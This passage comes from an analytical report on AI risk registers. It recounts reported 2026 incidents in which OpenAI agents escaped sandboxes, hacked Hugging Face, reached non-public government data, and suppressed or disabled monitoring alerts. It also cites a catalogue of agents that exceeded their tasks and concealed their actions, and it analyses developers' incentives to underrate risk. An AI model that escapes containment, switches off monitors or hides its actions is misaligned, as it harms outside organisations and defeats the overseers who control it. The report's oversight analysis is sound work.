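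Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, see missing safeguards as a wider pattern. At a briefing on 29 September, which Gioino reported on 2 October, Chan said of models inside AI companies that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He called this potentially a factor in recent incidents but didn't point to a specific one, so his statement adds little evidence. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both acknowledged that the safeguards were absent from the tests that went wrong.

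Chan also argued that companies' published evaluations may not represent how they use their models. That would happen if staff used a model without the safeguards it had when tested.

### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

In July OpenAI removed the shared software service from the research environment and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. By late August it required reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule covered all tool use.

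The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Making a pause the default is probably the most valuable of the changes, because on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test, and better detection alone wouldn't have corrected their decision.

In the technical report, the label "Changes made" covers some unfinished parts of OpenAI's plan, including tools that OpenAI "is developing", network access that it "is narrowing or removing", and tests that "will target" certain weaknesses. A risk manager who copied the label into a register's status column would record these unfinished controls as working.

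On 20 September, less than four weeks after the report, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, disclosed the incident within five days, and paused training more widely.

Training runs are "model execution" in the ordinary sense, so the sentence about sandboxes applies here at least as well as it did in July. The isolation failed again, even though OpenAI had promised to strengthen it. OpenAI responded much better this time. It took days to make the incident public, whereas in the summer it took almost eight weeks to get from the first signs to stopping the tests.

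In early October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts from the state's complaint. Many of the August changes depend on monitors. If one agent can both leave its sandbox and switch off its monitor, the sandbox and the monitor share a cause of failure.

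Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants SB 53 to require pre-release monitoring of frontier models, during training or evaluation, for potential serious incidents. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the current law clearly requires such monitoring, which would fit the narrow scope of OpenAI's framework.

### The Australian government websites

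California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, alleges that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A separate lawsuit by campaign groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and cites press reports from 23 September. These appear to be the same incident, which would mean the public learned of it roughly three months after it happened.

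Whether the sentence about the sandbox covered this case depends on the workload. According to OpenAI's technical report, some research workloads were allowed to read internet content through a centrally controlled channel. If the agents reached the Australian sites that way, the network restriction may have worked as configured, and OpenAI lacked a control on the agents' behaviour once they were online. If the agents were supposed to have no internet access, the sandbox failed, as it did in July. A stronger sandbox would be the right remedy only in this second case.

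OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and notifying the affected organisations. Such a review can uncover old incidents, but by then the company may have relied on a faulty control for months.

### Barriers that depend on a supplier

The shared service that failed in July was a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems so that agents could install software without direct internet access. The product had previously unreported flaws, and Wijk and colleagues understood that JFrog hadn't explicitly designed it to keep users' activity separate. JFrog could repair the flaws, but only OpenAI could decide whether a tool for distributing software was good enough to be part of a security barrier.

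A developer that hires a contractor to test its models depends on the contractor in a similar way. The developer's register may list the isolation of test environments as its own control, even though the contractor's engineers choose the settings. The developer then needs evidence from the contractor, such as a record of what each environment could connect to on the day of the test, because a contract that requires isolation doesn't show that the settings were correct.

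NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Meta found that their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. To learn which control failed in a case like Meta's, an outsider would need to know who configured the environment and who was responsible for watching it.

### Assessments that OpenAI said it would publish

A developer can also fail to provide evidence it has promised. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in this way at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of its framework's four categories for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework,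 but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices meet regulatory requirements, but it didn't explain why the tiers were missing.

The framework's wording partly supports both sides. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also says it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches, so a missing tier would be easier to defend than a missing assessment. OpenAI did publish tests of whether Astra would cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure, which is relevant to loss of control, but readers can't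 tell what rating the company drew from them.

OpenAI's internal files may contain the assessment, so an outside auditor should record the status as "evidence not provided" and ask to see it.

The Midas Project made an earlier allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous", and it had clarified this in the model's safety report. When a company explains what triggers a control only as it releases a model that might trigger it, outsiders cannot check what the rule meant before the release.

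California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on either claim when the filing was reported, and no ruling appears to have followed.

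### How many gaps nobody has noticed

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that the state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents from several developers clearly acted against their users' intentions. One company's private count is thus nearly twice as large, although the two use different definitions. In 25 of these 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection, and agents that conceal their actions well are the least likely to appear in any catalogue.

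A count of incidents also doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how many agents ran and how many were involved in each incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and one incident may involve a single agent or 700. The counts can't be used to rank companies either, because a developer that searches its old logs will find more failures than one that doesn't.

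Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a developer finds 80 incidents in its logs. Outsiders search the same logs and find 40, of which 20 are also on the developer's list. The developer found half of the outsiders' cases, so if it found half of all cases, the total is about 160. The two lists together contain 100 different incidents, which leaves about 60 that nobody has found. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the conspicuous incidents. Outsiders can't make this estimate for OpenAI from public information as long as the company has disclosed more cases to the state than to the public.

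Wijk and colleagues' search was thorough, but they had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and give outside experts broad access to the worst ones, including the ability to run the models involved.

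### A failed control or a wrong record

A control can fail even if the company accurately recorded it as working. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and an entry on 1 May that listed it as working could have been honest. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI emphasises an unusual combination of events and software flaws that nobody knew about. The state's case is stronger for July than for May. Once staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and especially after the June alert, it would have been misleading to list the sandbox as working without qualification.

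OpenAI's monitoring is a clearer example of a record that overstated a control, because the reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests and no attacker had to defeat them. However, this compares the monitoring only with OpenAI's published framework. The company's internal register may have described the gap correctly, in which case the board had accurate information that the public lacked.

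| Case | Control on record | What was in place | How long the gap lasted | Who found it | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face: isolation | Sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic | A sandbox that failed | Almost eight weeks from the first signs | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI found the source | Failed control, then a misleading record |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face: monitoring | Continuous monitoring | Network alerts, but no reasoning monitors on these tests | At least until the tests stopped in July | OpenAI, in its review | Record broader than the control |
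| OpenAI, Australian websites | The same sandbox | Depends on the workload's internet access | About three months from access to press reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | The same sandbox, with stronger restrictions promised in August | Internet restrictions that failed | Disclosed within five days | OpenAI | Failed control |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Monitoring and classifiers on public versions | Misconfigured tests without either | Possibly April to July | Anthropic | Wrong settings and missing coverage |
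| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meta | Unclear |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control assessments | Details published at each launch | Assessments under an older framework | From the June release | Midas Project | Evidence not provided; breach alleged |

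## Why companies lower or raise their own ratings

Suppose the imaginary developer's chief product officer learns that 30% of the auditor's fictitious security firms passed the customer checks. An accurate update would put the residual cyberattack risk above the tolerance and end the restricted release. But the officer is also responsible for sales, and could keep the product on sale by asking for a second test, arguing that real criminals are less convincing than the auditor's paperwork, or leaving the entry alone until next quarter. Any of these would be easy to justify.

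Downgrading can mean rating a risk lower than before, or lower than the evidence supports. A lower rating than before may be correct, for example if the company has fixed its customer checks, but a rating below what the evidence supports is wrong even if it has never changed.

### What a high rating costs

Under a developer's safety framework, a high rating creates duties, and most of them cost money. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter standard (ASL-3) that the company applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It also ran classifiers that need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra is a similar expense.

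A delay can cost a company more than the safeguards do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI decided Astra might have reached its Critical cyber threshold, the company put a two-week pause on training aimed at release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says staff cannot proceed until the training runs meet the new requirements. If a new model would earn $14 million a day, a two-week delay would cost about $200 million.

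A high rating may also limit who can buy the product, as it does for the imaginary developer. The company may have to explain the rating to regulators, and if someone is later hurt, a plaintiff's lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about the danger.

These costs can influence people who would never falsify a number. The imaginary developer's experts estimated the inherent cyberattack risk at 2% to 20% a year. With the central estimate of 8%, the residual risk is 0.19%, but with the lowest estimate it is about 0.05%, which is within the tolerance. The officer could use the lowest estimate, cite the expert who gave it, and believe that the others were too pessimistic.

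### When a lower rating pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment and their chance of being caught. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, apply this reasoning to banks, and it works for AI developers too. Let *B* be the benefit of a lower rating, *p* the chance that someone detects it and *F* the penalty. An unjustifiably low rating pays if

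*B* > *p* × *F*

Suppose the lower rating avoids the two-week delay, which is worth $200 million to the company, and detection would cost the company $900 million in fines and damages. The company can then expect to gain from the lower rating if the chance of detection is below 200 ÷ 900, or about 22%. If the only penalty were California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation, the company would gain even if detection were certain.

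The company receives the benefit now and pays any penalty later, which makes a low rating more attractive. If the company discounts future money at 20% a year, a $900 million penalty three years from now is worth about $520 million today, and the break-even chance of detection rises to 38%. A company that urgently needs money will discount the future more heavily, so it has more reason to give a low rating.

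Other costs work in the opposite direction. Detection may damage the company's reputation, and a lower rating may lead to an accident that harms the company whether or not anyone discovers the rating. Calling these costs *R* and *H*, a low rating pays if

*B* > *p* × (*F* + *R*) + *H*

Suppose the reputational damage is $600 million. If weaker safeguards raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost the company $5 billion, the company's expected loss from it, *H*, is $50 million. Ignoring the delay, the break-even chance of detection falls from 22% to 10%. However, a catastrophe that cost the company $5 billion might cost everyone else $500 billion. The expected harm to others would then be $5 billion, a hundred times the $50 million in the company's calculation.

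Employees can make a false rating much more likely to be detected. If 20 people know that a rating is too low, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If only three people know, the chance is about 6%. A manager who restricts access to the evidence, even for good security reasons, therefore makes it less risky to keep a false rating.

### Banks that rate their own risks

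Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, money from their owners that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. A lower risk estimate reduced the requirement, so banks had an incentive to keep their estimates low, much like an AI developer that rates its own model.

Banks in Germany moved their loans to the new system gradually from 2007. Two banks might therefore have lent to the same firm and both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, with only one bank's estimate affecting that bank's capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year. These lower estimates reduced capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual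 default rates for all the loans under the new system would have increased the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied, because the interest rates they charged were similar or higher. But they didn't lower their estimates when they moved an existing loan to the new system. The underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform, so Behn and colleagues concluded that the reform had changed banks' incentives and made their risk models less accurate. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if evaluators gradually began to prefer tests the developer's models pass, without anyone changing a score.

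American regulators can compare ratings even more directly, because several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined estimates that 15 banks reported for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same loans. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third. That value determines how much capital the loan requires.

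The pattern persisted after Plosser and Santos accounted for lasting differences between the banks, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion. Both findings make it less likely that poorly capitalised banks are simply less cautious. Their estimates also explained less about the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left out information they used when setting those rates.

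Disagreement between two raters isn't proof of bias, though. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that banks also disagree because they use different models and have different private information.

Begley and colleagues studied trading losses, which test a bank's rating much faster than loan defaults do. Each bank states a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Across 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013, banks exceeded their stated loss an average of 0.54 times a quarter. That average is close to the expected rate, but it combines 0.09 in the calm years before 2007 with 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

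The crisis might have surprised every bank, so the study compared banks within the same quarter and controlled for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its stated figure 1.17 more times, on average, in the next quarter. Banks underreported their risk most when the whole financial system was under stress and regulators most needed accurate figures.

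The penalty system adds more evidence. Regulators impose extra costs on a bank after its fifth excess loss in a year. Banks just past this point, which had already incurred many of the costs, had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. Bad models could cause some excess losses, but there is no obvious reason a bank's model would get much worse at exactly the fifth one.

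Penalties may have less effect on how banks choose their models. Sizova found that banks were more likely to switch to models that implied higher capital requirements, but that the effect was small.

These studies show that ratings tend to fall where a low rating is worth more and harder to check, though they cannot show what an individual banker intended. For an AI developer, these conditions would arise shortly before an important launch, when the company is short of money or a competitor is ahead.

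### The hazard rating of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an assumption about people can lead a company to rate a risk lower than the evidence supports. The aircraft had software, MCAS, that automatically pushed its nose down in some conditions. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

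Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, explains that the rating depended on pilots quickly recognising and correcting the problem. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that failure would set off. In the accidents, the crews faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

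Boeing had earlier evidence that pilots might respond more slowly than it assumed. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as catastrophic if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them, and that Boeing eventually assumed a response time of four seconds or less. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. "The reaction time was long," one employee wrote to another that November, according to Fortune (2020). A second employee had reacted faster in another session and thought the question needed more analysis. According to CBS News, six internal reports recorded the slow response, but Boeing didn't tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules didn't require it to.

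In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after this change, and the rating did not change. Aviation Week, summarising a congressional investigation, reports that Boeing failed to rerun its safety assessments on the updated software. Both accounts could be true if pilots flew the new version in the simulator but nobody redid the full analysis.

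It is less clear whether Boeing chose the rating to save money. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty assumptions, production pressure and weak oversight. A passage quoted by AirInsight is the best evidence of a financial motive. In 2013, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because Boeing feared higher costs and more certification and training work.

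That is evidence that costs affected how Boeing presented MCAS, but not that they determined the "major" rating. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. The rating could have been too low even if every engineer who approved it sincerely believed it was right. The rating still mattered because a higher one would have required stronger design safeguards. The original MCAS could activate on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

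### Where the comparison with AI fails

A trading desk tests its risk rating every day, and the Boeing error became apparent within two years of the aircraft's certification. An AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe may go untested for much longer. If the company rates the chance at 0.1% a year and the true chance is 1%, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. Experience alone would therefore expose the error too rarely to deter the company, even at the 10% break-even point, so deterrence has to come from the risk that an auditor or employee will expose it.

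AI developers also have more freedom over the rules than banks or Boeing had. A developer writes its own danger thresholds and usually decides which safeguards each one requires. A bank may be able to adjust its risk model, but it can't rewrite Basel II, and Boeing couldn't redefine "catastrophic". Regulators approved the German banks' models in advance, whereas no authority has to approve a frontier developer's method of rating risk.

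Some differences between AI developers and banks make developers less likely to underrate risks. A developer can present a dangerous ability as a technical achievement, while a bank gains little from announcing that its loans are dangerous. Many AI employees also joined their companies because they worry about catastrophes, so they may be more willing to object than a bank's loan officers. The bank studies are good evidence that self-ratings respond to incentives, but because of these differences, their percentages can't be used to estimate how far off AI ratings are.

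### Score, threshold and required control

A company can reduce what it has to do about a risk by changing the score, the threshold or the control that the threshold requires. The imaginary developer's cyberattack entry could change in any of these ways:

| What changes | Example | What a reader of the register sees |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The company uses the lowest expert estimate, 2% a year, instead of 8% | Residual risk falls from 0.19% to about 0.05% |
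| Threshold | The company redefines Critical so that it can rule the category out | The same test results, but a lower category |
| Required control | The company no longer requires vetting for customers who want advanced cyber functions | The same score and category, but weaker protection |

A changed score is the easiest change to notice, because the old and new numbers are in the same units. Someone who compares only the ratings will miss a change to the required control. The banks in the three studies lowered their scores, but the best-documented changes at AI developers are to thresholds and required controls, perhaps because developers publish their policies and rarely publish numerical estimates of risk.

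### Anthropic's May 2025 security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the standard.

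Anthropic called the revision minor. It also said that ASL-3 security is mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and that it planned to keep improving its defences against insiders. That is a reasonable order of priorities, since a company can't build every defence at once.

Whether the change was minor depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders. The policy applied the term to people with access to systems that process model weights, which could mean a few engineers or much of the technical staff. An outside criminal who hijacks one of their accounts would gain the same access, so an exclusion meant for disloyal employees could also weaken protection against outsiders.

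Anthropic changed the requirement just before it had to meet it, which is a reason for suspicion. But a company might find out that a requirement is unrealistic only when it tries to comply, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding an expense. A published estimate of how many people the exclusion covered would have helped outsiders decide whether it was.

Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment before it would have applied. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to define the ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the May 2025 policy did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. A marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, but the main version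 history did not explicitly mention it.

### Clarifications that raise a threshold

Two of Anthropic's changes in 2026 concerned thresholds. One threshold referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate. Doubling that is probably harder, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

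In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly helped a competent team but couldn't replace the best specialists might cross only the old threshold.

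Anthropic also presents this change as a clarification. The old wording may have covered help that made little difference, in which case the new threshold is more accurate. A company could show this by rating its latest model under both versions. If the ratings match, the wording matters little for now, but if they differ, the company has to explain why the more dangerous rating was wrong.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

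In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk everyone already faces, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the situation, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

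Suppose OpenAI's controls miss 1% of attackers and a rival's miss 40%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI's miss rate rise to 39%. The condition about overall risk is therefore more important, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The clause also gives a company a reason to look hard for weaknesses in competitors' models, since each one it finds could reduce its own costs.

The argument for the clause is strongest for dangers that a rival's model has already made unavoidable. If anyone can download a model that designs a particular attack, another company achieves little by blocking the same request. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that escapes supervision adds to the danger, however careless the first developer was.

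### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In December 2025, METR had counted eight developers, including Anthropic, whose policies set conditions for halting development. Such a pledge is the most expensive control a developer can promise because it can stop the company's main business.

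Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about the rewrite, gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
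- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety rules.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaced some binding commitments with public goals, and promised to grade its own progress and publish a report on its risks every three to six months.

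These reasons are plausible, but they don't fully justify dropping the pause. It is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it in a policy and break it, but a pause pledge is meant for exactly the situation in which a company can't build adequate safeguards. The reasons also leave out the argument that a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. That could be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and it also supports whatever earns the company more money.

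The post doesn't mention the pause pledge. Anthropic's version history links to marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of version 3.0, which changed the most. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the statement doesn't restore the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

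The Future of Life Institute's evaluators described such weakened commitments as "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That criticism is fair for the pause pledge but less fair for Anthropic's policy as a whole, because the company added some checks at the same time. It now requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Since late April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

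### Ratings that cost the company money

Developers sometimes act on a higher risk rating when they could have kept a lower one. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed the stricter standard. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk in February 2026, and in August it restricted work on Astra before confirming the Critical rating.

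In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product as well as some computing power. Anthropic also appears to have raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in 2026, from "very low" to "low", which a company interested only in appearances would not have done. It is hard to tell how large the increase was because there are no published numbers behind the two labels.

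OpenAI's decisions are still compatible with the detection-and-penalty model, in which caution can be the profitable choice when detection is likely and the penalty is high. After the attack on Hugging Face, journalists, regulators and outside investigators were watching the company closely. Another incident would probably have been discovered, and the penalty would have been much larger after a public warning.

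Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way, because in May 2025 no Californian or European law punished a developer for giving a model too low a rating. Anthropic says its policy worked as an "internal forcing function" that made staff build safeguards before a launch. But Anthropic raised the model's rating after narrowing the stricter security standard earlier that month, which made the standard less demanding. An outsider who looked at only one of these changes would misjudge how cautious the company had been.

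Developers sometimes add requirements too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models reached the old thresholds. Anthropic had dropped a commitment when it rewrote its policy at a similar point. The timing of a revision is therefore a reason to read it carefully, but doesn't show whether the company has weakened or strengthened its rules.

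### High ratings as publicity

Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate dangers to advertise their products. A model described as too dangerous for the public sounds powerful, which may make security firms want it. Nobody appears to have tested this claim systematically, but it could be checked. If a high rating is mostly advertising, we would expect the company to publicise it near a launch, keep selling the product and avoid most of the costs of the rating.

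Astra partly fits this description. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Restricted access can also become a sales channel. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

The claim that OpenAI wanted only publicity fits less well with what OpenAI gave up. It had restricted work on Astra for weeks before the launch. OpenAI also said its September pause hurt its competitive position, though it had an interest in emphasising this because it was arguing for rules that would bind its competitors too. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left it with no new product to advertise, and a company that wanted only publicity could have announced the rating without pausing anything.

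Anthropic's handling of biological risk is also evidence that companies do not routinely exaggerate their risk ratings. The company had hoped to use crossed thresholds to persuade governments and other developers to act, so a definite high rating would have served its political aims. Instead, it reported that the evidence was ambiguous and complained that the ambiguity weakened its case.

Publicity is probably a secondary reason for companies to give themselves high ratings. If a high rating brought the imaginary developer $50 million in extra sales, the net benefit of a low rating would fall from $200 million to $150 million. In the simple version of the model, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 22% to about 17%, making underrating less attractive. The danger of exaggeration is greatest when a high rating requires few safeguards, because the company then gets the attention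 while spending almost nothing.

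## Why public bodies lower or raise their ratings

Officials in a government department that rates the danger of an AI-enabled cyberattack have reasons to care about the rating, even though the department has no launch to delay and no customers to lose. A high rating may embarrass a minister, or force the department either to pay for a remedy or to admit that it has none. But if the attack then happens, a low rating will look much worse.

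### Blame and the length of a job

The political scientist Christopher Hood describes these pressures in *The Blame Game* (2011). In his account, people blame an official when they see a harm that somebody could have avoided and think that the official was responsible. Hood sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three groups, and each has an equivalent in a risk register:

- Presentational strategies change how the harm looks. An official might move a risk from red to amber because a minister is about to face questions on it.
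- Agency strategies move the responsibility. A department might hand the risk to an agency, or share it among so many bodies that nobody clearly owns it.
- Policy strategies rely on procedures that are easy to defend. An assessor might use the standard scoring method where it fits badly, because few people get into trouble for following the rules.

Fear of blame can also raise a rating, since an official who rated a danger high can point out afterwards that ministers had a warning. Whether it raises or lowers the rating depends partly on how long the official expects to stay in the job. Suppose a high rating brings the official one unit of trouble now, and a low rating brings 30 units if the disaster happens before they leave. The low rating is then safer for the official unless the chance of disaster before they leave is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. A disaster with a 1% chance each year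 has about a 2% chance of happening during a two-year posting and a 4.9% chance during a five-year one. The same official would therefore do better to rate the danger low in the shorter posting and high in the longer one.

These numbers are invented, and an inquiry can criticise officials long after they have changed jobs. Still, the calculation suggests that officials who change jobs often will tend to underrate rare disasters. Who can read the register also matters. If only colleagues can see the warning, it might harm the official by a tenth of a unit, and a high rating would benefit the official whenever the chance of disaster was above about 0.3%. An official who wanted protection would therefore put the warning in an internal register and keep it out of the public one.

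Money can also push a rating up or down. A body that wants funds to reduce a danger gains from rating it high. For example, in the late 1950s the US Air Force forecast far more Soviet long-range missiles than the Army and Navy did, and it stood to gain the most from an American build-up. In September 1961 a new national estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, far below the Air Force's forecasts. The Air Force may have been honestly cautious, but the services had access to much the same intelligence, so comparing their forecasts is similar to comparing the ratings that banks gave the same loans.

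If the danger comes from the body's own programme, the financial incentive is instead to lower the rating, because a high one may persuade funders to cancel the programme.

### NASA's two estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

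Estimates for the shuttle's main engines alone varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---:|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne had a commercial interest in selling its engines, yet its engineers thought failure ten times more likely than NASA's managers did. A rater's job and how closely they work with the hardware may affect a rating as much as whether their employer is public or private.

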